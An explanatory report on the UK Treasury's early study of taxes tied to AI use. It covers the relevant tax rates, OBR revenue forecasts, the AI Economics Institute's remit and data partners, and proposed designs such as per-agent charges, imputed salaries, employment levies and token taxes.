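# The UK Treasury's study of taxes tied to AI use

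## The Telegraph report and the taxes it concerns

The UK Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, is studying how it could raise money if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over so much paid work that taxes on wages bring in less. Income tax and National Insurance contributions (NICs), which are deducted from pay, supply about 44p of every pound the government receives. When someone loses a job, both payments stop, as does the employer's own contribution on top of the wage. Software that does the same work earns no wage to tax. The firm using it may make a bigger profit and pay more tax on that, but the extra tax may not make up for what the government loses in wage taxes.

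### What the Telegraph reported

The study became public in mid-November 2026 through a report in the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper. The details here come from two Arabic-language accounts of that report: El Balad's *مخاوف فقدان الوظائف تدفع بريطانيا لدراسة فرض ضريبة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from an Egyptian news site, and Okaz's *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*, from a Saudi daily. The two agree on the substance. Officials and academics are working on the problem within the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), a research unit that the Treasury shares with the science ministry, and they are considering whether some of the tax burden should move from labour to capital. The options under discussion are:

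- a tax on owning or running AI systems
- a tax on services that robots perform
- higher taxes on the profits and capital gains of firms that benefit from AI

The first two would be new taxes. The last could work through existing British taxes, with either higher rates for everyone or special rates for some firms. El Balad and Okaz do not specify how it would work, and neither gives a rate, a start date or an expected yield.

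The list reflects a fear that job losses would cut revenue from income tax and National Insurance. Okaz explains that this could happen even as firms became more productive and profitable, with a growing share of their earnings going to owners instead of staff.

According to El Balad, the Telegraph's sources described the talks as early and any policy decision as distant, partly because the government does not want to make Britain less attractive to AI investors and talent. Okaz adds that the talks do not amount to a decision to impose a tax, or to a preference for any one design. The Telegraph report is therefore decent evidence that officials take the problem seriously, but it gives little indication of what they will do about it.

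### Studying, proposing and adopting a tax

The Treasury is studying taxes tied to AI use and may never recommend one. Headlines can easily blur the difference between studying a tax, proposing one and adopting one. For example, the title of a law firm's notice of 15 November, Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors' *AI Tax* (2026), begins with the name of a tax that does not exist, although the notice's summary correctly calls the Treasury's work an examination.

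In August 2026 the Oxford professor Ben Ansell called for an international token tax, a charge on the units of text or data that an AI model processes and produces. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) describes Ansell's publisher, the Institute for Public Policy Research, as close to the leadership team of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The proposal is not government policy, though that connection makes it easy to mistake for it.

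Ministers normally announce a new tax in a Budget, the Chancellor's main statement on tax and spending, and Parliament then passes it in a Finance Bill. No AI tax has reached that stage. As of March 2026, under the previous Chancellor, ministers had rejected levies on companies that replace workers with AI, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*.

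The Finance Bill for 2026-27 contains a measure that relates to AI but does not tax its use. It would update the powers of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to obtain the digital records behind a tax calculation as evidence in investigations. Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation* explains that those records might include a taxpayer's exchanges with a chatbot.

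### How the main taxes work

Five taxes matter for the options above. The rates here are for the tax year from April 2026 to April 2027. The government's Spring Forecast in March did not change the rates of income tax, National Insurance or VAT (Shah, 2026, *Spring Forecast summary 2026*).

**Income tax** falls on most kinds of personal income. The first £12,570 a year is tax-free. The rate is then 20% up to £50,270, 40% up to £125,140 and 45% above that. The tax-free allowance gradually shrinks to zero for people who earn more than £100,000. Scotland sets its own rates on earnings. Employers deduct the tax from wages under a system called Pay As You Earn (PAYE). Self-employed people and many investors declare their income after the tax year ends.

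**National Insurance contributions** are charged on earnings, but not on rent, interest, dividends or capital gains. This is a large part of why money earned from work can be taxed more heavily than money made from assets. An employee pays 8% on pay between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2% on anything higher. The employer pays a separate 15% on pay above £5,000, with no upper limit.

**Corporation tax** is charged at 25% for companies with profits above £250,000 and 19% for those with profits of £50,000 or less, with a sliding scale in between. Profit is income minus costs, which include wages, employer NICs and software subscriptions. A company that cuts its wage bill and keeps its sales therefore has more profit to tax.

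People pay **capital gains tax** (CGT) on the increase in an asset's value when they sell it. The rate is 18% or 24% depending on the seller's income, and the first £3,000 of gains each year is exempt. An investor whose AI shares triple in value owes nothing until they sell. Companies do not pay CGT; their gains count towards the profit on which they pay corporation tax. So the reported option of taxing the "capital gains of firms" could mean either more corporation tax on companies' gains from selling assets or more CGT on founders and shareholders who sell their stakes in companies.

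**Value added tax** (VAT) adds 20% to the price of most goods and services. A registered business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to HMRC, so the final customer bears the tax. Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* compares the taxes on an employee with the 20% VAT on an AI subscription, but most businesses can reclaim that VAT. It is a cost mainly for firms such as banks and insurers, which cannot reclaim all of it because their main services are exempt from VAT.

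For example, an employee on £35,000 who lives outside Scotland pays £4,486 in income tax and £1,794 in employee NICs, and takes home about £28,720. The employer pays another £4,500 in NICs, leaving aside a relief for small employers, and so spends £39,500 in total. The government collects about £10,780, or 27% of the employer's outlay. Economists call this share the tax wedge.

Suppose the firm replaces this employee with an AI service costing £15,000 a year, and its sales do not change. Its profit rises by £24,500, and its corporation tax, at 25%, rises by £6,125. After accounting for the lost taxes on the employee's pay, the government is £4,655 a year worse off.

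The figures for the AI service are invented, and the result depends on what happens next. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, the government collects much more tax than before, because it receives both the wage taxes and the extra corporation tax. If the worker stays unemployed and claims benefits, the government loses more than £4,655. Shareholders may owe income tax on larger dividends. The AI supplier may pay tax on its £15,000 in Britain or abroad, or pay hardly any. If competition pushes the firm to cut its prices, the extra profit shrinks and customers keep the money instead.

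### What each tax raises

The best current figures come from the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), which the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent official forecaster, published with the Budget on 28 October. They are forecasts because the tax year still has months to run. The amounts below for income tax and NICs are approximate because they are calculated from each tax's share of GDP.

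| Tax | Forecast for 2026-27 | Share of all receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | about £366bn | 28% |
| NICs | about £213bn | 16% |
| VAT | £186bn | 14% |
| Corporation tax (excluding North Sea oil and gas) | £107bn | 8% |
| Capital gains tax | £26bn | 2% |
| Everything else | about £418bn | 32% |
| All receipts | £1,316bn | 100% |

Not all income tax and NICs revenue depends on jobs. About £63bn of income tax comes through self-assessment, much of it from self-employed people, landlords and shareholders. Excluding that, income tax and NICs raise £516bn, or 39% of receipts. This is closer to the revenue at risk if employment falls, but still somewhat too high because it includes tax on private pensions.

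Employers pay most NICs. AB magazine, an accountancy title, puts their bill for 2025-26 at £148bn, including a small levy for apprenticeships. According to the OBR, all NICs raised a little over £200bn that year.

The government has also frozen the main thresholds for income tax and NICs until April 2031. As pay rises, more of it crosses into taxable bands, so revenue grows faster than wages. The OBR estimates that one extra percentage point on both earnings growth and inflation brings in £7bn a year on average, about £2.5bn more than if thresholds rose with prices. The freeze presumably also increases the revenue the Treasury would lose if AI held pay down.

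Published figures for capital gains tax (CGT) differ by almost a factor of two, mostly because they refer to different years or come from different forecasts. Receipts were a little under £14bn in 2024-25 and rose 78% to £24.3bn in 2025-26. One reason is that investors rushed to sell assets before the autumn 2024 Budget, which they expected to raise the rate, and the tax on those sales came in a year later. In March 2026 the OBR expected receipts to fall to £20.8bn in 2026-27. By October it had reassessed the timing of the sales, decided that less of the rise was temporary, and raised the forecast to £25.6bn. Its one-year-ahead forecasts for CGT have missed by an average of 24.5%, compared with 4.3% for total receipts.

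The small size of CGT matters more than its volatility. If the £516bn from income tax and NICs fell by only 5%, the loss would be about as large as everything CGT raises. Higher tax on gains could help replace lost wage taxes, but it could not replace them alone unless gains grew enormously. Corporation tax is the more serious candidate because its base is four times as large.

### What the October 2026 Budget did

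The tax measures that the OBR describes in the Budget of 28 October include no tax on AI, robots or computing. The Budget's tax changes cost the government £1.7bn in 2026-27, largely because of a freeze in fuel duty and a temporary end to VAT on household electricity. By 2031-32 they raise £7.5bn a year, almost half of it from collecting existing taxes more effectively.

Several of the other changes do fall on profits and on income from assets:

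- Tax rates on savings and property income rise by 2 percentage points in April 2027, to 24%, 44% and 49%. This comes on top of a rise of the same size that the previous year's Budget had already set for that date. The UK government's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) also shows a 2-point rise in the two lower rates on dividends from April 2026.
- A surcharge on bank profits doubles from 3% to 6% between January 2027 and March 2028. The OBR expects it to raise £1.5bn, after allowing for £190m lost because some banks move profits out of the country.
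- Companies must spread the tax relief on much of their equipment over a longer period. Each year they may deduct 12% of its remaining cost, down from 14%, although a separate first-year allowance goes up from 40% to 50%. The net effect is to raise about £1bn a year.
- From April 2028 new rules make it harder for company owners to take money out of a business at CGT rates when they would otherwise pay the higher rates on dividends.

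The change to equipment relief is the Budget measure closest to a robot tax, since robots and servers are equipment. But it applies equally to ovens and printing presses, and the OBR does not link it to automation in its account.

From April 2027, qualifying founders of high-growth or innovative companies will pay CGT at 10%. Some founders of AI companies could presumably qualify, so the government had just cut the tax on some of the gains that, according to the Telegraph, its officials were thinking of taxing more.

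The government did single out AI for spending. Days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package worth more than £600m of investment, according to Koopman (2026) in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*. HM Treasury's notice, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), lists helping home-grown AI firms to expand among the package's aims. This fits the account of the Telegraph's sources, who described the government as anxious not to drive such firms away.

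### Labour share and effective tax rate

Two terms help describe the Treasury's worry more precisely. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns £100 and workers receive £60 of it, the labour share is 60%. An *effective tax rate* is the tax paid on a kind of income, divided by that income. The employee in the earlier example pays £6,280 in income tax and employee NICs on £35,000, an effective rate of 18%.

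If some income moves from wages to profits and the total stays the same, the revenue lost is

amount moved × (effective rate on wages − effective rate on profits).

If £10bn of income moved from wages, taxed at an effective rate of 30%, to profits, taxed at 20%, the government would collect £2bn instead of £3bn, a loss of £1bn. If the two rates were equal, it would lose nothing, however far the labour share fell.

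In a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from the same mechanism, in which AI lowers labour's share of income and so erodes the traditional tax base. The OBR has modelled a fall in labour's share for Britain, using a narrower measure, wages and salaries as a share of GDP.

The formula leaves out growth. If AI makes the whole economy larger, wages can shrink as a share of income and still rise in pounds, and the revenue from taxing them can rise too. A falling labour share is therefore a reason to check the public finances, but it does not prove that there is a shortfall.

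### Three responses and four questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what Britain should do. Some want to tax AI directly, through a charge on tokens, computing or the machines themselves, so that the government still collects revenue when work moves from people to software. Others would leave AI alone and rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing profits, capital gains and spending, at the same rates whether people or machines did the work. A third group would add no AI tax now, because the damage to revenue has not yet appeared and a tax could slow the growth Britain needs to pay its bills.

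They disagree about four questions. How much revenue would Britain lose if wages shrank as a share of the economy? Is AI already reducing jobs and pay, or does the weak labour market have another cause? Does the current tax system push firms to replace workers it would otherwise make sense to keep, and would an AI tax correct that or just make useful tools more expensive? Could Britain collect such a tax on its own, when many of the companies that sell AI and many of the computers that run it are abroad?

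## What the Treasury has set up and what ministers have said

In July 2025, when an MP asked about AI and the public finances, a Treasury minister pointed to the OBR's work. By October 2026 the Treasury had its own research unit for such questions and was giving it more money. Ministers' position on tax changed much less. They announced training, investment and research. When an MP asked directly about a tax on AI agents, the reply was discouraging.

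### Written answers in 2025

MPs can send written questions to a government department, and a minister replies in writing. The replies are usually brief and cautious, so it helps to compare each one with the question.

The July question was whether the Treasury had produced internal modelling of AI's possible effects on the public finances. Emma Reynolds (2025), then a Treasury minister, did not say in *Economic Situation* whether it had. She described the OBR's role as official forecaster and cited its long-run report of that month. The OBR had noted that faster productivity growth than expected could significantly improve the public finances, and that AI might help bring it about, though the size and timing of any boost were highly uncertain. Reynolds presented AI as a possible gain for the Treasury and did not mention a possible loss of revenue from wage taxes.

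An MP then asked what assessment the Chancellor had made of AI's effect on the tax base, meaning the income, profits and spending that are taxed. Reynolds (2025), in *Taxation*, answered on 4 September that the Treasury carries out a wide range of analysis and works with the science ministry to understand what AI may do to the economy. Reynolds added that the OBR might estimate the effects "where sufficient evidence exists". The answer contained no assessment of the tax base. Officials may have had an unpublished one, but nothing in the wording suggests it.

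In October 2025, James Murray, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, was asked whether the government would introduce fiscal or regulatory measures to soften AI's impact on jobs. In his reply, *Employment* (Murray, 2025), he described the government's plans for AI-led growth and a partnership with technology firms to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, but did not mention tax.

The most direct exchange followed on 4 November. An MP had asked about charging businesses an equivalent of employer NICs for each AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) that did work people used to do. Dan Tomlinson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Treasury that employer NICs depend on employees' earnings. Since AI agents have no earnings, it was "not clear on what basis employer NICs would be levied".

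Tomlinson's answer describes National Insurance correctly, but the MP had asked about an *equivalent* tax, which could use a different base, such as the price the firm pays for the software. Tomlinson did not rule that out. The answer does reveal a practical problem with charging per agent, because a firm can run one copy of a model or a thousand, and someone would have to decide how many "workers" those copies count as.

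### From the Mais Lecture to the launch

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced the institute on 17 March 2026 in the Mais Lecture, an annual speech in the City of London. *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026) set out four aims for the government's AI strategy: to secure enough computing capacity, to compete in fields where Britain is strong, to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and to equip workers for the change. As part of the fourth aim, the institute would monitor AI's effect on productivity and the labour market, and help the government act "swiftly and appropriately" so that working people did not lose out.

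Reeves did not propose an AI tax in the lecture, but did argue for taxing wealth when defending the tax rises of the previous two Budgets. Reeves said that returns on what some people own had often outstripped the wages others earn, and that taxing wealth more would shift incentives towards work, enterprise and investment. This is close to the reasoning for moving tax from labour to capital, but Reeves applied it to the existing economy and did not connect it to AI.

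The government's view of jobs at the time gave it little reason to make that connection. Just before the lecture, a Treasury minister said that embracing AI would not lead to job losses "overall", according to AJ Bell's *UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive*. If that is right, the risk to revenue from wage taxes is much smaller, but some remains because pay can lag behind profits even when nearly everyone has a job.

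The institute opened on 8 June at the government's first AI Adoption Summit. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves cited an OECD estimate that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over ten years, worth up to £140bn of extra output by 2035. In a press release the same day, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the government promised more than £200m to help companies adopt AI.

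Ministers launched the institute at a summit meant to get firms to use more AI. A tax on owning or running AI systems would make that more expensive. A tax on profits would not conflict with the summit's aim in the same way, because a firm pays it only after making money, whether from AI or anything else.

### What the institute is for

The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the AIEI as a joint research organisation. A government press release from August refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the second parent has apparently changed its name and shape since then. The founding paper from the AI Economics Institute (2026) gives it two functions:

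- to build and analyse evidence on how AI is affecting the economy
- to develop models and scenarios of what it might do next

The first involves collecting data on which firms use AI, how deeply they use it, and what then happens to their productivity, staff and pay. Much existing research measures "exposure", or which tasks AI could perform. The institute wants to know what firms have actually done with AI, which is more useful for a tax forecast because an accountant whose work AI could do still pays income tax while employed.

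The second function connects assumptions about AI to results for the whole economy. The AI Economics Institute (2026) acknowledges in its prospectus that existing models tend to rest on untested assumptions and that their results can be highly sensitive to them. One such assumption concerns the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with software when software becomes cheaper. If they do so readily, cheaper AI moves income from wages to profits; otherwise, labour's share of income may hold steady or even rise. Two teams that agree about the technology could therefore give the Treasury very different estimates of lost revenue.

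Two of the prospectus's research questions relate directly to tax. One is how AI is affecting the split of returns between capital and labour, and what this means for households. The other is the plausible range of outcomes for output, jobs, prices and public finances under different paths of adoption. The prospectus proposes no tax. Departments make the policy decisions, and both founding documents state that the institute is "not a policy-setting body".

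The institute is modelled on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and recruits specialists from outside the civil service. It has taken over the science ministry's Future of Work Unit and its contacts with trade unions and employers. A director and a chief economist run the work under the chair. According to the founding paper, the institute will also have an advisory board drawn from universities, business and labour-market bodies.

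### Simon Johnson

The chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The British government had already made him an AI ambassador in November 2025, with a brief to speed up adoption while ensuring that people at all levels of education and skill share the benefits, according to MIT's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025).

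*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), a policy memo Johnson wrote with the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, argues that the American tax code puts a heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that invest in software to automate their work. The memo recommends taxing hiring and investment in automation software more equally, to reduce companies' tax incentive to choose automation over technology that makes workers more useful.

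A government could do that by cutting taxes on employment, taxing equipment and software more heavily, or doing some of each. The recommendation is therefore closer to shifting tax from labour to capital than to a special tax on AI. It also concerns the United States, where investment reliefs and taxes on pay differ from Britain's. The person in charge of the research has already published the view that the tax treatment of workers and machines matters. But the memo is not the institute's policy, nor is it evidence that Johnson suggested the options reported in the Telegraph.

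### The companies that supply the evidence

No public body knows how much British firms use AI or what they use it for. The institute plans to combine several sources. It will explore with HMRC and the Office for National Statistics what official data researchers could use, and it inherits an arrangement with LinkedIn that provides data on skills and hiring. Employers have also agreed to share information about their use of AI at work. The institute's paper gives their number as more than 20, while the press release of the same day lists 33 organisations. The list includes large users of AI, such as HSBC, NatWest and BT, companies that sell it, such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

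The government also signed a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The four companies committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about AI use across the UK, building on data and analysis that AI developers already publish. Under the statement, a working group was due by the end of June 2026. The statement does not require any company to share a particular dataset.

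Many of these organisations would pay an AI tax, or pass it on to their customers, if Parliament enacted one. The suppliers count tokens for billing, so they hold the figures that would show how much a token tax could raise. A company that expected such a tax might be slower to share those figures. It might also prefer to release studies in which AI helps staff over studies in which AI replaces staff. But a supplier looking for customers also has reason to exaggerate how much work its product can take over.

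The founding documents offer some protection against this. The prospectus promises "robust legal, ethical and security standards" for all the data the institute holds or uses. The plan to link private data with official records is probably the better safeguard, because payroll records could show whether jobs and pay fall at firms that adopt AI, regardless of how those firms describe what they are doing. The founding paper also acknowledges that any single AI platform provides only a partial picture, and it invites challenge from academics and civil society.

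Neither document sets out a conflict-of-interest rule for companies that provide evidence on questions where they have money at stake. Ordinary civil service rules presumably cover the institute's staff, but they would not cover a company's choice of which figures to share. Outsiders may also find it hard to check the results, because the institute has committed only to publishing "selected analysis".

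For these reasons, the institute should say clearly whose data went into any estimate of what an AI tax would raise or cost. None of this makes the arrangement improper, since Britain could hardly study AI use without the companies that can see it, and tax authorities routinely consult the industries they tax.

### A new Chancellor and more money

Reeves was still Chancellor when she gave her Mansion House speech on 14 July 2026 (Reeves, 2026, *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*). Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month and John Healey took over the Treasury. AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham at first, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, but the new government kept the institute and soon expanded its role. At a G20 meeting at the end of August, Healey confirmed plans to open it to cooperation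 with other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The plan covers sharing information and evidence but not coordinating taxes, though governments that wanted to coordinate taxes would probably need to agree on the evidence first.

Ministers also began to talk more openly about large job losses. In late September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an event at the Labour Party conference that a contingency plan for severe disruption to the jobs market was a top priority. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* that the plan could include changes to labour policy and regulation. Narayan said there was no evidence so far that AI had reduced overall employment in the UK, but that the government had to take the possibility of an "unprecedented" impact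 seriously. This is a noticeable change from the assurance in March that there would be no losses overall, though the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

In October, HM Treasury announced an additional £23m for the institute over the next three years, or a little under £8m a year. The money is for research on productivity, growth, jobs and living standards, and to support Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the same announcement, the Treasury also cited £10m a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry, but did not explain how the two figures fit together. The £10m may include money that the institute already had.

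For comparison, the AI Security Institute received an extra £120m in the same package, and a new biosecurity lab is to get up to £200m of credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits are separate from the AIEI, but they show that the government depends on some of these companies for more than data. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the AIEI's share of the funding, which is unsurprising because techUK signed the data agreement. Its response also suggests that the industry did not regard the institute as the first step towards a tax.

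Healey's comments on tax gave the industry little cause for alarm. In the week before the Budget, the radio station LBC ran a headline reporting that the Chancellor had dismissed calls to raise capital gains tax because of worries about growth (linked from Paul, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*). Higher capital gains tax was among the options the Telegraph reported about three weeks later.

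### The remit and the press account

Most of the work that El Balad and Okaz attribute to the institute fits its published remit well. The prospectus includes scenarios for the public finances and the split between capital and labour. The institute has also said that "live policy questions" will shape its research and that its research outlook will change as new questions emerge.

The list of taxes is harder to classify as analysis or policy. Estimating what a tax on AI systems would raise, without recommending it, would be analysis, but choosing between that tax and a higher rate on profits would be policy, which belongs to Treasury ministers. The press accounts do not make clear where the list came from. If the institute's staff drew it up, that would suggest an academic exercise, but if Treasury tax officials brought it to them, that would suggest the Treasury had started to compare tax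 designs.

El Balad and Okaz quote no Treasury response to the Telegraph story. In their accounts, the reassurance that decisions are distant comes from unnamed sources, not a named minister. Tomlinson's answer of November 2025 is probably still the most direct ministerial statement on taxing AI that replaces workers. It did not rule out such a tax, and it predates the change of prime minister and Chancellor. If Healey wanted to take the question further, the Treasury would usually consult on a specific design, with draft rules and a revenue estimate.

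## The case for taxing AI systems directly

If the Treasury did consult on an AI tax, it could choose from at least six designs, which would base the tax on agents, salaries, lost jobs, tokens, computing or a service such as miles driven. Supporters of these designs mostly make the same two arguments, one about revenue and one about time.

### Revenue and time

The revenue argument is that when software replaces a worker such as a payroll clerk, hospitals still need the money that the worker's wage taxes supplied, so the government should tax what the software costs or earns. The recruiter James Reed argues that tax systems have historically changed to reflect where wealth is generated, according to GMX. Charles Radclyffe, who runs an automation company in Wales, writes in *The UK Needs an AI Strategy Grounded in Reality* (2026) that AI companies are in effect taking money from the government,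 because nobody pays income tax or National Insurance on the work their products do.

Probably the strongest reason to tax AI use directly, on top of corporation tax, is that a direct tax could raise money that corporation tax would miss. Three Oxford researchers, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), make this case in *Position*. A multinational can transfer its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country and book the profit there, but it still bills each customer in a particular place. A tax on use could therefore apply to a sale to a British customer even if the supplier reports no profit in Britain.

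The other argument is that a tax would give the government more time to respond to job losses. Radclyffe told the BBC in May 2026 that a "minimum wage for robots" would slow the uptake of AI and give the government a tool to use if the damage to jobs became too disruptive, NDTV reported. Governments can also adjust a tax more easily than they can rewrite direct regulation, as the Michigan law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. When Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress", a remark that Fortune (2026) quoted when Gates returned to the idea this August. Radclyffe would presumably accept that the tax would slow progress, since he wants it to slow the uptake of AI.

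The two aims need very different rates. In the earlier example, a firm replaces a £35,000 employee with a £15,000 AI service and leaves the government £4,655 a year worse off. If the firm could deduct an AI levy from its taxable profit, a levy of about £6,200 would make up the loss. But the AI would then cost the firm £21,200, against £39,500 for the employee, so the firm would still replace them. The levy would have to reach £24,500 before the two cost the same, and at that rate it might raise very little because few firms would buy the service. A smaller levy would change the decision only where the two costs were already close. This difference in rates supports the conclusion in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) that governments should match any AI tax to a specific harm and objective.

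### A charge per agent

The simplest idea to explain is a charge on AI agents similar to employer National Insurance contributions (NICs). A firm would pay it for each agent that does work a person used to do. City AM reported that Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister, has pointed to the gap such a charge would fill.

As the Treasury pointed out in November 2025, agents have no earnings, so the charge would need another base. Applying the 15% employer NICs rate to the price of the software would produce a bill of £2,250 on the £15,000 service. This is easy to check against an invoice, but the bill shrinks as AI gets cheaper, which is when replacing people becomes more attractive. A fixed fee per agent avoids that problem, but agents are hard to count, since a firm could give one agent the work of twenty.

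Radclyffe's own pricing suggests a third tax base. His company charges clients the minimum wage for each hour that its AI estimates a person would have needed for the task. HMRC could apply the NICs rate to the same amount. The seller's software makes the estimate, which could invite manipulation, but if the same estimate determined both the invoice and the tax, the seller's incentive to raise it for the invoice would at least counter the incentive to lower it for the tax. The minimum wage would also undervalue the work of a replaced solicitor.

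### Oberson's imputed salary

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, considered an income tax on an imputed salary, which is an estimate of what people would have earned for the work the machine does (Oberson, 2017). The model is a Swiss tax on people who live in their own homes. They pay tax on the rent they could have charged, which puts them on a more equal footing with tenants.

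CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, has published a two-stage version of the tax. At first, the company using the AI would pay tax on the hypothetical salary, and perhaps social security contributions too. Later, if the law recognised AI systems as taxpayers, the system itself would owe the tax.

If Britain charged the firm in the example all the tax that it and its employee used to pay on the salary, the firm would owe £10,780. The AI would then cost £25,780 including tax, which is £13,720 less than the employee. That saving would add to the firm's profit and bring in another £3,430 of corporation tax, so the government would collect more than it did before the replacement. A tax meant only to protect revenue could therefore use a much lower rate on the imputed salary.

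The hard part is deciding when there is a salary to impute. Spencer Bastani, a Swedish economist interviewed by Transformer, says it is difficult to tell a machine that replaces labour from one that only makes capital more productive. Suppose accounting software lets one clerk do the work of three. HMRC could say that the software has replaced two clerks, while the firm could say that it has made one clerk much more productive. A new company that had never employed clerks would have no earlier payroll to compare with. The tax would also encourage firms to keep one person nominally in charge of each system and describe the system as that person's tool.

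Oberson's paper suggested defining a robot by its use of AI and a sufficient level of autonomy. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor in Texas, thinks autonomous agents may be easier to define for tax than older robots that follow fixed instructions. That may be right for the clearest cases, but autonomy comes in degrees, and a supplier could make a system nominally less autonomous by adding a button for a human to press.

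Some versions are simpler. CDBF mentions a flat-rate tax that approximates the value robots create. Oberson, in *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps*, describes a tax that rises with the ratio of robots to sales. Neither requires estimating a salary, though the ratio again raises the problem of counting machines.

Oberson says that people dismiss the idea of making the AI system itself the taxpayer as science fiction. He replies that a company is also a legal invention that pays tax. Avi-Yonah expects many technology firms to put autonomous systems inside companies anyway to limit their liability. The change would matter less for revenue than it sounds. A machine has only the money its owner leaves with it, so in practice the owner would pay the tax.

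### A levy on employers who replace many workers

In a Commons debate on 8 July 2026, Neil Duncan-Jordan, the Labour MP for Poole, called for an "employment levy" on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI. He wanted it alongside training subsidies, programmes to move people into sectors short of skills, and job subsidies, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026). Gates made a similar proposal in August to tax firms that replace people with AI and robots, according to Realtid's *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?*.

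Employers would pay the charge, most simply as a fixed sum for each job lost above a threshold. At £6,200 a job, a firm that cut 500 jobs above the threshold would owe £3.1m. Unlike a charge on AI use, it would cost employers nothing if AI displaced no one, and a hospital or factory that adopted AI but kept its staff would owe nothing.

But someone has to establish why each job was cut. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, told the same debate that a company having a bad year can easily say it is hiring fewer graduates because it is investing in AI. With a levy in force, that company would blame weak demand instead, and so would companies that really had replaced people. Employers could also stay just below the threshold, or not replace staff who left. Radclyffe had already noticed firms recruiting less without making widespread cuts, which a levy on redundancies would not cover. Nor would it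 cover a start-up that took an older rival's customers with a tenth of the staff.

Better records would help with some of this. Duncan-Jordan wants employers to be required to disclose their use of AI, and Mitha (2017), a former HMRC official, urged reporting requirements for companies that deploy robots. But Irwin and colleagues give an automation levy a low rating for ease of auditing, and the incentives above suggest they are right.

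### A token tax

Suppliers already count tokens for billing, so the government can tax tokens without working out whose job AI has replaced. A token tax comes in two forms that work quite differently.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage markup on token sales. If a supplier bills $1 for tokens and the rate is 10%, it owes the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would keep the records, check the token count and report the total. Suppliers with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing. Rates could vary by model family and language, because the same sentence breaks into more tokens in some than in others.

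The American investor Mark Cuban has instead suggested charging commercial AI providers a flat rate of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to the newsletter ranbeer. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports that the politician Mallory McMorrow included a token tax in a plan to protect American workers. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) said in May that the idea was gaining serious political momentum. Some companies that might have to pay have raised this tax or a similar one. Anthropic has discussed a tax on tokens sold to end users, and OpenAI called in April for a tax on automated labour in the United States, according to CHC's *An AI tax in the UK*.

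The most important choice in Irwin and colleagues' design is to tax only "end users", meaning final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They follow Korinek and Lockwood in this, to avoid discouraging investment. But the firm that replaced its £35,000 employee would then pay no token tax, while a pensioner with a chatbot subscription would. The ranbeer newsletter proposes the opposite, a tax on corporate use but not on individuals. A government that wants to recover lost wage taxes from the firms replacing workers has to tax business use and accept some of the lost investment that the Oxford design avoids.

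Suppose a firm uses 10 billion tokens a year at an average price of £4 per million, for a total of £40,000. A flat tax of 40p per million tokens, roughly Cuban's ceiling in sterling, would add £4,000, and so would a 10% markup. The price and the amount of use are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Case | Tokens a year | Price per million | Spending before tax | Flat tax of 40p per million | 10% markup |
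|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10bn | £4.00 | £40,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Same work, three times the tokens, same price per token | 30bn | £4.00 | £120,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Same work, three times the tokens, a third of the price per token | 30bn | £1.33 | £40,000 | £12,000 | £4,000 |
| Price falls 90%, same use | 10bn | £0.40 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £400 |
| Price falls 90%, use rises tenfold | 100bn | £0.40 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £4,000 |

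In the first three rows, the firm gets the same work done, but the flat tax triples when the firm chooses a wordier model, even if that model costs no more to use overall. National Law Review makes this criticism of token taxes generally, arguing that less efficient models can generate far more tokens for the same task, so the tax bill depends on the model as much as on the value of the work. A markup avoids this when the wordier model is correspondingly cheaper per token.

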